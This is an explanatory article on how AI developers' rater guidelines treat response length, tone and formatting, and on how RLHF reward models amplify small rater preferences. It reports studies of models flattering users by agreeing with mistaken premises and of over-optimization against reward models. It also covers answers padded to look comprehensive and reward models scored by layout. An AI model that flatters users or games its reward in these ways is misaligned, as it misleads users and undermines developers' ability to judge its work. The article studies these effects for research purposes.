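# Rater guidance on response length, tone and formatting

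## How raters' choices teach a model its style

Rater guidance consists of the written instructions that AI developers give to raters, the people who judge their models' answers. Researchers also call raters "labelers", "annotators" or "trainers". Some are paid and others volunteer, and their judgements are used to train and test assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Much of the guidance is about substance, meaning whether an answer is true, safe and responsive to the request. The rest is about style, which covers how long an answer is, how much doubt it expresses, how polite it is, and whether it uses plain paragraphs or headings, bullet points and bold type.

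Raters need guidance on style because training can turn a slight preference among them into a fixed habit of the model. Researchers have documented this best for length. The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, describes it as a three-part system in which developers collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and then optimize the assistant against that reward model while keeping it close to its starting point.

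### From a comparison to a score

Raters teach a model its style through preference comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two or more answers to it, then marks which is better and sometimes by how much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes one such effort in unusual detail. A team at OpenAI wanted a model that wrote good summaries of Reddit posts, and it hired raters through a freelancing platform and two labeling companies. For each pair of summaries, the rater marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons, and the team usually collected only one judgement per pair. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) sampled several replies to the same message and had its raters rank them, which gives a comparison for every pair in the ranking.

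A comparison records which answer the rater chose but not why. If one rater picks the longer answer because it supplies a missing fact and another picks it because it looks thorough, the data is the same.

To turn these marks into something a training algorithm can use, developers build a reward model. They start from a language model, add an output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the whole until the numbers fit the raters' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

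P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. For each comparison, the training procedure penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is therefore much larger for a confident wrong prediction than for an unsure one.

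As an invented example, suppose raters compare many pairs of answers that are equally correct, clear and useful, but one answer in each pair is longer, and they choose the longer one 60% of the time. Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives r(longer) − r(shorter) = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. At this stage the scores match the raters' choices: putting 0.41 back into the formula gives 60%.

### From a score to a habit

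The exaggeration happens in the next step. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues trained on the reward-model score minus β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer had become since training began. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and they used 0.05.

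The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Because β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that if a share p of raters prefers an answer, the optimal policy weights that answer by p raised to the power 1/β. Developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100. The same holds for direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

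If the starting model in the invented example gives the longer and the shorter answer equally often, and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the longer answer become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The trained assistant then gives the longer answer 98% of the time. The table shows the results for other strengths of preference under the same assumptions.

| Raters choosing the longer answer | Reward gap | Longer answers after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
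|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 52% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% | above 99.9999% |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a penalty, the optimum is to always give the highest-scoring answer, even if its lead is small.

The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the longer answer only 10% of the time before training, the same 60% preference at β = 0.1 would raise that to 86.5%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) reports that for one model, Llama-2-7B, the starting probabilities within pairs of answers tended to lie near 0 or 1, while those implied by the reward model were much more even. The starting model can therefore matter as much as the raters. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so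 a value of β from one project means little in another. Real training also only approximates the optimum, because data and computing power are limited.

If raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, which is much larger than the 0.41 for length. But the assistant can usually write an answer that is both correct and long and earn both rewards, so a small preference for length can shape its replies even when raters care far more about accuracy.

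Sharpening can also improve a model. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. If raters split 60/40 because tired or hurried people only partly noticed a real difference in quality, pushing the model to the majority's answer works like a majority vote and improves it. But identical scores can also come from a preference that has nothing to do with quality, and then the same push produces padding.

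The mechanism applies to much more than length. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that people like almost equally, where the optimal policy would almost always use the same one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Optimization makes any measurable trait of an answer more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with e^(r/β) among the starting model's answers. It therefore can't amplify a trait that the starting model never shows or always shows.

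They studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each of a set of prompts with a mistaken premise, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the best-scoring of several replies raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others, so optimization strengthened preferences the reward models already had. Their analysis also shows that winning most comparisons does not guarantee a higher average score, because a few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the other reply can outweigh many narrow wins.

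### How the length problem came to light

Stiennon and colleagues suspected that length could distort their results, so they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Their models still learned to write longer summaries than the human ones. To measure the effect of length, they fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate those choices at equal lengths. The preference for their models over the human-written summaries fell by about 5%, though raters would still have favored the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over an equally large model trained without human feedback.

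The team also varied how strongly they optimized against the reward model. Raters found that light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Both ideas appeared two years later in OpenAI's post launching ChatGPT, which listed among the model's limitations that it was often "excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases. The company blamed over-optimization and biases in its training data, namely that "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The word "look" implies that some of those answers were not more comprehensive. OpenAI gave no figures to support this diagnosis of its own product.

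Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 model outputs with a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset and found that scores rose strongly with length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of RLHF's measured improvement came simply from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to open-ended questions; Stack, which treated upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites as preferences; and RLCD, in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply.

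In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, but the scores of the reward model trained on them had a 0.72 correlation with length. After PPO, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. The gain within bands, which length can't explain, was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The researchers note that the Stack answers were already near the length limit before training, so they had little room to grow.

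Another experiment replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, it won 64%, compared with 63% for PPO. The raters were language models standing in for people, and they may themselves favor length. Still, the training improved something other than length. The length-rewarded WebGPT model averaged 118 tokens, yet it won more often than the longest of eight answers from the starting model, which averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Perhaps the penalty for drifting from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler and left fuller description as the easiest way to write more.

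Later work suggests that length bias is harder to correct in isolation than it had seemed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. They argue that length carries some real information about quality and is entangled with other traits, so reducing the training pressure on one trait shifts it to another. Among 30 published attempts to correct biases of this kind, they found none that reported enough evidence to certify success.

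### Taste, instructions and training

A model may be wordy because raters like long answers, because the guidelines tell raters to choose them, or because training turned a slight preference for length into a strong one. The data mix these causes together, but some of the experiments partly separate them.

Guidelines can lead raters to prefer longer responses without mentioning length. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters a list of six qualities in rough order of weight, with "Concise" fifth. A rater who chose a longer summary because it captured more of the post was following the instructions. Another OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), told raters to judge each summary by how well it used its length, and found that length had an insignificant effect on judged quality.

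People also tend to prefer longer answers when they have no rater guidelines. On Stack, where site visitors voted on answers, the longer answer won 59.6% of the time, more often than on WebGPT. That figure may partly reflect quality, since visitors may have been rewarding real detail. Working conditions may also play a part. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the circumstances in which people label can bias many raters in the same direction, and that hiring more raters under the same circumstances would not average out the bias.

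The effect of training is clearest when people and a reward model judge the same items. Stiennon and colleagues had raters edit summaries to improve them, then asked other raters to choose between the original and edited versions. People preferred the improved version 88.6% of the time when the edit had lengthened the summary and 76.2% when it had shortened it, a difference of about 12 points. For the largest reward model, the figures were 89.2% and 66.0%, a difference of 23 points. The reward model had learned from human choices but favored length more than the humans did, even before any assistant had trained against it.

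Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favor length because it is easier to pick up from the data than the finer qualities raters respond to. Their reward models stayed uncertain about most training pairs. In most of the pairs where they became confident, rightly or wrongly, they scored the longer answer higher. When the researchers removed examples from the RLCD data until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

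## What published guidelines cover and where they rank style

Some developers ask raters one question and otherwise trust their judgement, while others give them a manual with rating scales, an order of priorities and worked examples. Guidelines can influence a model's style only if they mention style, and how much they influence it depends on what they rank above style.

### From a single question to a manual

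*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's early data collection, which gave raters almost no guidance on style. Raters chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate collection, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. Most of the data came from US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from freelancers on Upwork. Anthropic largely let raters decide what "helpful" meant, reasoning that human feedback is most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. It also hoped that a wide variety of judgements would make up for lighter checking.

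They told raters that lying isn't helpful, but they did not expect much fact-checking. Raters often preferred replies with web links that did not work. A link makes a reply look well sourced, so these raters may have been rewarding appearance, much as OpenAI's trainers did when they chose answers that looked comprehensive.

Short instructions can give almost as little guidance on style. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asks raters to move a slider from 1 to 8 towards "whatever answer you personally find more useful". It warns against answers that break off mid-sentence, promise to do the task without doing it, or drift into an invented conversation between a person and an AI, but it has no rule on length, tone or layout. *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from Mercor, a company that supplies expert raters, tells raters to rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and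 harmlessness, in that order, and to explain any trade-off in writing. The ranking rules don't include style, but the prompts can still influence it. Raters write the prompts themselves, and the sample tells them to keep prompts open-ended, encourage detailed answers, and avoid yes/no questions. Data collected this way would contain few cases where a one-line answer is best.

OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, went further and defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples of each. They cover style only within those definitions, listing clear language and not rambling as examples of helpfulness, and treating people with kindness as an example of harmlessness. The raters were contractors from Upwork and from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt.

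Volunteers for OpenAssistant, a project by the non-profit LAION to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, had longer instructions. The project released its data in April 2023. LAION's *Guidelines* list dos and don'ts for each task, such as writing the assistant's replies, playing the user, or ranking replies that others had written. The writing advice covers politeness, friendliness, concision, warnings on risky topics and markdown. When ranking, volunteers should put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost", then penalize missing warnings, poor formatting and superfluous detail. LAION did not rank those penalties, so volunteers had no rule for choosing between an unformatted reply with a proper warning and a well-formatted one without it.

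The guidelines for NVIDIA's HelpSteer series are among the more detailed ones published. For the first release, in November 2023, raters scored single answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons. Scale AI assigned each pair of answers to three to five raters, who scored both answers, chose the better one and explained the choice in writing. The guidelines set out an order of priorities, define three strengths of preference and include worked examples. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the guidelines to more than 40,000 comparisons. Over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part, and those who judged science or programming tasks needed a relevant degree or work experience. Scale AI managed the raters for English-language tasks,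 and the translation company Translated managed those for 13 other languages.

The table shows which matters of style each document covers.

| Document | Length | Doubt and warnings | Politeness and tone | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | left to raters | left to raters, apart from honesty | left to raters | left to raters |
| Lambert, 2023 | no, apart from cut-off answers | no | no | no |
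| Mercor, undated | no | no | no | no |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | yes, under helpfulness | yes, on false premises | yes, under harmlessness | no |
| LAION, 2023 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | yes | yes, on uncertainty | no | yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | yes | yes, on uncertainty | only unwarranted changes of style | yes |

NVIDIA gave the HelpSteer3 raters a detailed manual but had them skip any prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. These prompts draw disclaimers most often, so the comparisons contain little evidence on whether disclaimers are welcome.

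### A specification for the model

OpenAI now publishes a much longer account of how its assistants should answer, and its link to raters is less direct. When OpenAI released the first version in 2024, *Introducing the Model Spec* announced that it would serve as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The document's defaults included expressing uncertainty and being "thorough but efficient". RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* reported that OpenAI had not yet used the document this way, though parts of it drew on the company's earlier instructions for such work.

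By October 2025, the main text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) no longer read like a manual for raters. It consisted of direct instructions to the model, preceded by an overview for human readers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names people as the primary audience, but the people it lists are OpenAI's employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. The company describes the *Model Spec* as a shared framework for training and evaluation, but not a complete account of how training works. Raters may therefore work from it, from separate instructions based on it, or from something else.

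OpenAI still revises the text. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 18, 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Advice on presentation can go out of date too. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that earlier models should show their work before giving the answer to a hard calculation. Newer models learned to do this in training, without the rule.

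InstructGPT and HelpSteer rank the qualities of an answer, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. Since September 2025 the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Tone and style are at the lowest level, guideline, so the assistant may adjust them to the context even if nobody asks. Truthfulness and objectivity are one level up, and only an explicit instruction can change them. A rater who applied this scheme would treat OpenAI's preferred style as a starting point and mark down an answer that kept to it against the user's wishes.

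### Two orders of priority

Several of these documents rank an answer's substance first and use style to settle close cases, but they differ in how strictly they separate the two. For InstructGPT, OpenAI changed the order of its criteria between stages. It told raters labeling the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, though they could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless if the stakes were low. Rambling counts against helpfulness, so it generally carried less weight in the final evaluations.

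NVIDIA's two sets of guidelines offer a cleaner comparison, since the later one builds on the earlier.

| Rank | HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction following | Overall helpfulness |
| 2 | Correctness | Correctness and completeness, with instruction following ahead of factual accuracy |
| 3 | Formatting | Coherence and clarity, including formatting |
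| 4 | Clarity, including needless length | Succinctness, only when all of the above are tied |
| 5 | | Simple or complex language, only when all of the above are tied |

In 2024, raters were told to settle trade-offs in favor of the higher-ranked item, so a correct answer in one dense paragraph beats a well-laid-out answer with an error. The ranking puts formatting above clarity, which is harder to defend because headings and bullet points exist to make an answer easier to understand. A rater who applied the ranking literally would choose a neatly formatted answer over a plainer one that explained the matter better.

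The 2025 guidelines remove that problem by making formatting one of several things that contribute to clarity. They also stop treating length as good or bad in itself. Raters still rate each answer from succinct to verbose, but NVIDIA told them that this rating should usually not directly affect their choice. An answer that is long because it contains irrelevant material loses on clarity, and one that is short because it omits something loses on completeness.

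The drawback is that the first item is vaguer. Raters score overall helpfulness after considering every other quality, including style, and that score is supposed to be the basis for which answer they choose and how strongly they prefer it. An answer that looks impressive could therefore gain an advantage on the first item, before the rater reaches the lower ones. The 2024 order makes this harder because its first item tests more narrowly whether the answer did what the prompt asked.

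The raters' written justifications give some indication of how they applied the 2025 order. Wang and colleagues searched them for words about each quality. Words about correctness appeared in 49.4% of the justifications, words about coherence in 49.5%, and words about verbosity, such as "concise", "thorough" and "detailed", in 31.2%. That is a lot for a quality meant to decide only ties, though a rater who praises a "detailed" answer may mean that it is complete. For programming tasks the share rose to 38.0%. The researchers think this is probably because the instructions for those tasks drew attention to whether the code had enough comments. If so, an instruction about one kind of detail made raters think more about length in general.

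Raters using the 2024 guidelines mentioned verbosity in 46.5% of their explanations. The earlier explanations were more than twice as long, which left more room for any topic, so this figure doesn't show that the new order made raters less interested in length.

### When the user asks for a format

Both sets of HelpSteer guidelines treat a table or numbered list as a matter of formatting or clarity if the prompt doesn't mention layout. If the prompt asks for a table, providing one is part of following instructions, and raters should treat a missing table as a more serious fault than untidy formatting.

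A requested format is part of the task. Someone who asks for JSON, a standard data format, may plan to feed the answer into a program, and correct facts in paragraphs would be useless to them. If guidelines treated all layout as low-priority style, raters would forgive this failure whenever the paragraphs contained slightly better facts, and the model would learn that it can ignore format requests. Ranking all layout highly would instead lead raters to reward tables and headings that nobody wanted.

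One of the 2024 examples shows the distinction. The prompt asks for a list of four ways to increase oxygen emissions, labeled with lower-case letters starting from D. One answer follows the labeling, while the other uses capitals. Capital letters would be trivial in most answers, but here the guidelines list them first among the reasons for rating the other answer "much better". The losing answer also makes false claims about respiration, so it is unclear how much the capitals would count alone.

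The 2025 guidelines apply the same reasoning to the complexity of language, which raters judge against what the prompt would lead one to expect. If a user asks for a PhD-level explanation and receives one that a child could follow, the answer fails on correctness and completeness. A technical answer that an average adult can't follow rates lower on clarity if a more accessible one was possible. The rater therefore has to decide what the user asked for before deciding how much a stylistic fault matters.

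### How strong a preference can be

After choosing the better answer, HelpSteer raters say how much better it is. They can choose from three strengths in each direction but can't call a tie, because NVIDIA wanted them to look closely at small differences instead of staying neutral. They can also mark both answers as invalid. The 2024 guidelines define the strengths roughly as follows.

| Strength | Value (m) | When to use it | What differences of style can justify it |
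|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | Minor differences or personal taste, with none in instruction following or correctness | Minor differences in clarity or formatting |
| Better | 2 | One answer is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate | One of two correct answers is clearer or better formatted |
| Much better | 3 | One answer is correct and the other isn't, or only one follows all the instructions | Major differences in readability and formatting |

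Raters may use any preference strength in the table because of formatting, including the strength used for a correct answer over a wrong one. The order of priorities determines which answer wins when formatting and correctness conflict, but it doesn't limit how strongly a rater may prefer the better-formatted of two correct answers.

The 2025 guidelines keep the line about major differences in readability and formatting, but tie the strength of a preference to the overall helpfulness scores. "Slightly better" corresponds to a difference of at most one point on the five-point scale, "better" to one or two points, and "much better" to two or more. A rater who marks a well-formatted answer as much better must also score it at least two points higher for helpfulness. This makes "much better" harder to give for appearance alone, but only if raters score helpfulness first and don't adjust the scores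 afterwards to match their preference.

The earlier data suggests that raters already kept their preferences roughly in line with their helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues found that 93.4% of strong preferences accompanied a difference of three or four points in helpfulness. Formatting would have to be very bad to lower an otherwise equal answer's score by three points on a five-point scale, so raters probably rarely chose "much better" for formatting alone. But the same raters gave both judgements, and a reader who finds unbroken text tiresome may well mark it down on helpfulness too.

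Raters also use the same scale differently. In the HelpSteer3 data, preferences on English-language general, science and programming tasks clustered around "better" in either direction, while those on multilingual tasks clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer judgements than Translated's raters did. They also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

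### What a strong label weighs in training

Ratings of preference strength matter only if the developer uses them. Anthropic also let its raters indicate how strong each preference was, but it used this only to discard comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. That probably removed many pairs whose replies differed only in a small point of style.

NVIDIA's researchers compared three ways of training a reward model on the same labels. The ordinary method uses the Bradley-Terry penalty and ignores strength. Another method, which they took from earlier work by other researchers, subtracts m from the difference in scores before applying the sigmoid, so that a "much better" answer has to lead by three points to incur the penalty that equal scores would incur under the ordinary method. Their own method multiplies the penalty by the strength:

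Loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A is the answer that raters preferred. The table shows the penalty under this formula.

| Lead of the preferred answer in score | Slightly better (m = 1) | Better (m = 2) | Much better (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

In every row, the last column is three times the first, so a pair labeled "much better" affects the reward model's training as much as three copies of the same pair labeled "slightly better". The formula doesn't include the reason for the label, so a pair in which one answer is false and a pair in which one answer is merely hard to read get the same triple weight if raters label both "much better".

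The invented example from the previous section shows how this can enlarge a bias. Suppose that 100 pairs of equally correct answers differ only in formatting, and that raters choose the more formatted answer in 60 of them. If every choice counts equally, the best-fitting lead for the formatted answer is 0.41, as it was for length. Now suppose that raters marked 30 of those 60 choices "much better" and the other 30 "slightly better", and marked all 40 choices of the plainer answer "slightly better". If "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", the formatted answer has a total weight of 30 × 3 + 30 × 1 = 120, against 40 for the plainer one. The best-fitting lead rises to ln(120/40) = 1.10, the same as if every choice counted equally and raters had chosen the formatted answer in 75 of the 100 pairs.

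If all of those labels had the same strength, the weights would cancel and the earlier gap of about 2.2 between correct and wrong answers would not change. The reward for formatting would have grown from about a fifth of the reward for correctness to half of it, even though the guidelines rank correctness higher and no more raters had preferred the formatted answer.

This formula gives more influence to the raters who feel most strongly about a point of style. If raters split evenly, the side with the stronger labels would prevail. There is a good argument for this, since a strong preference is less likely to be noise than a slight one. Wang and colleagues intended the formula to make the model learn more from pairs that people know to be very different. It causes a problem only when raters feel strongly about something the developer ranked low.

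NVIDIA's processing of the labels softens the effect. For each pair, the researchers kept the three judgements closest together, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. An average that rounds to 3 requires at least two votes for "much better" and a third for "better", so one rater's strong preference for bullet points can't triple a pair's weight on its own. The same step weakens the rule that favors brevity. When two answers are tied on everything else, raters are supposed to mark the shorter one as slightly better, which gives it the lowest weight. If one of the three raters prefers the longer answer, the average rounds to zero and the pair drops out of training, as 22% of the samples did.

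Capping purely stylistic differences at "slightly better" would be a simple way to make the weight of a label follow the order of priorities, but neither version of the guidelines does this.

The published results favor weighting by strength overall. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the better answer is already known. The ordinary method and the subtraction method both scored 91.5, and the weighted method scored 92.7. On the subset that pairs good answers with great ones, the weighted method scored 83.5 and the ordinary method 80.3. When they started from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the ordinary method scored 92.7 and the weighted method 93.7.

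But RewardBench is a poor test of whether the weighting made formatting count for too much. The HelpSteer3-Preference researchers later pointed out that in some of its math problems, the correct solutions display the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading. A reward model could score well on those pairs by responding to the layout.

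## Writing the rule on length

A rule on length takes more interpretation than a rule on correctness, because a hundred words can be too many for one prompt and too few for another. Raters need to know roughly how long an answer to a given prompt should be. They also need to know what to do when two answers are equally good but one is longer, because habit influences their choice most in those cases.

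### How long an answer ought to be

NVIDIA's HelpSteer raters scored the verbosity of each answer from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose). In the 2025 guidelines, Wang and colleagues defined the scale relative to the "length expectations set by the prompt". They give the example of a yes-or-no question, where "yes" alone is succinct and an answer that also restates the question and gives a reason is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore get opposite ratings if they respond to different prompts.

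Raters score an answer's length, not its quality. They give a 5 to an answer that is very long for its prompt, whether the extra length is repetition or "rich and insightful detail", and they can give a 1 to a brief answer even if it is wrong. They rate the answer as a whole, so a very long list usually counts as verbose even if every item is short.

Raters who agree on the definition can still give different scores, because each has to guess what the prompt calls for. If someone asks whether Python has a built-in function for sorting, "yes" answers the literal question, but most people who ask probably want the function's name. A rater who takes the question literally would call "Yes, sorted()" slightly long, while one who thinks about what the person will do next would call it as short as it can be.

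Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) removed this guesswork in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* by deciding the right length in advance. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts that need only a short answer. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty, such as a row of dots, and call for a brief request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

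Each prompt comes with a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. The researchers cut each baseline down until removing anything more would have made it wrong or unclear, and they rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its answer exceeds the baseline:

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

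L is the length of the model's answer and B is the length of the baseline. "Yes" is one of the benchmark's baselines, so NVIDIA's example applies directly. Suppose the question is whether 17 is prime. "Yes" has 3 characters and scores 0. "Yes, 17 is a prime number, because no whole number other than 1 and 17 divides it." has 82 characters and scores 79. A HelpSteer rater would also call the longer answer verbose, but wouldn't necessarily prefer the shorter one.

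Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models. For each model, they averaged the median scores on the three kinds of prompt. The table shows five of the ten least wordy models, with all figures in extra characters.

| Model | Overall | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Kimi K2 (0905) | 44.7 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
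| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2 | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, came first by a clear margin. The order below it is less certain, since the 95% interval for GPT-4 is about 21 characters either way. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date would explain about 4% of the variation. If there were no trend, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The results cover only models available by the end of 2025.

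The differences between prompt types matter more to someone writing guidelines. Grok 4 Fast added almost nothing when the answer was a line of code but more than 150 characters when it was a simple fact, while GPT-5.2 was wordiest when the prompt was unclear. On factual questions, models added context and caveats, and on coding requests they added headings, explanations and repeated code. A rater who has only a general warning against wordiness has to recognize each of these kinds of extra text separately.

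YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, because it uses prompts that almost any model can answer. That makes it a poor guide to harder questions, where some of the extra text may help the model get the answer right. In 2024, Wang and colleagues asked nine models how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Eight answered two. The ninth listed the letters one by one and correctly counted three. YapBench would treat everything but the number as excess. This is less of a problem for reasoning models, which can count before they write the visible answer. YapBench leaves hidden reasoning out of the score when the provider reports it separately.

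### Wordings that leave length to the rater's judgement

The simplest rule treats excess length as a fault. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT by listing not rambling among its examples of helpfulness. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which collected preference data and built a reward-model test in Chinese, similarly told raters under helpfulness that answers should "avoid excessive or redundant information".

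A rule that covers only excess length requires the rater to notice the excess and decide how much it matters. This works for answers that wander or repeat themselves. It works less well for a well-organized answer with two unnecessary paragraphs, which few people would call rambling. OpenAI later attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to its trainers' preference for such answers. The rule also gives the rater no reason to mark down an answer that is too short, although other rules on completeness may do so.

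LAION told OpenAssistant volunteers to look for the reply that best answered the user and not to rank replies "based on how long and short they are". A separate instruction told them to penalize superfluous details only if those details obscured the requested information and made up a large part of the message. A reply whose last third is unnecessary could therefore avoid a penalty if the answer is easy to find.

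A volunteer can sincerely follow LAION's rule to disregard length when ranking replies and still favor long ones, because people who like long answers seldom think of themselves as rewarding length. They think they are rewarding thoroughness, which the rule allows. The rule also forbids choosing the shorter of two equally good replies because it is shorter, so a volunteer who obeys it strictly has no way to break the tie. LAION gave different advice to the volunteers who wrote replies, telling them to be concise but to include details that "relate to and expand upon the user's request".

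Guidelines can also give reasons for both longer and shorter answers. OpenAI's 2024 default for its models, "thorough but efficient", is a brief example. A fuller version might list reasons to write more, such as a request for a lesson or a complete document, and reasons to write less, such as a simple question or a reader in a hurry. The rater then weighs these reasons for each prompt. Unlike a warning against rambling, this approach covers answers that are too short. But two raters can choose opposite answers and each cite a reason from the list, so a reviewer can't call either of them wrong. Such a list may be more useful to people writing answers, who have to settle on one length, than to people comparing two finished ones.

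### Wordings that treat padding and omission separately

NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines cover length in two places. Under clarity, the lowest of the four priorities, Wang and colleagues told raters to penalize "unnecessary verbosity" and irrelevant extra information. The definition of "slightly better" includes a tie-break rule that favors the shorter answer.

Raters therefore have to decide whether the extra material is irrelevant and, if it is not, whether it improves the answer. This is hardest when the material is on topic but nobody asked for it. Under the clarity item, raters should also prefer answers that make things clearer through an "explanation or introduction". A rater could defend treating an opening sentence that restates the question as either a helpful introduction or unnecessary verbosity. In one published worked example, the preferred answer is the longer one, partly because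 of its additional facts.

The raters paid attention to length. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the written explanations, and it found that 23.6% discussed verbosity, compared with 61.4% for correctness and 30.3% for coherence. A later keyword search found about twice that share for verbosity, perhaps because it counted words such as "detailed", which often praise an answer for being complete.

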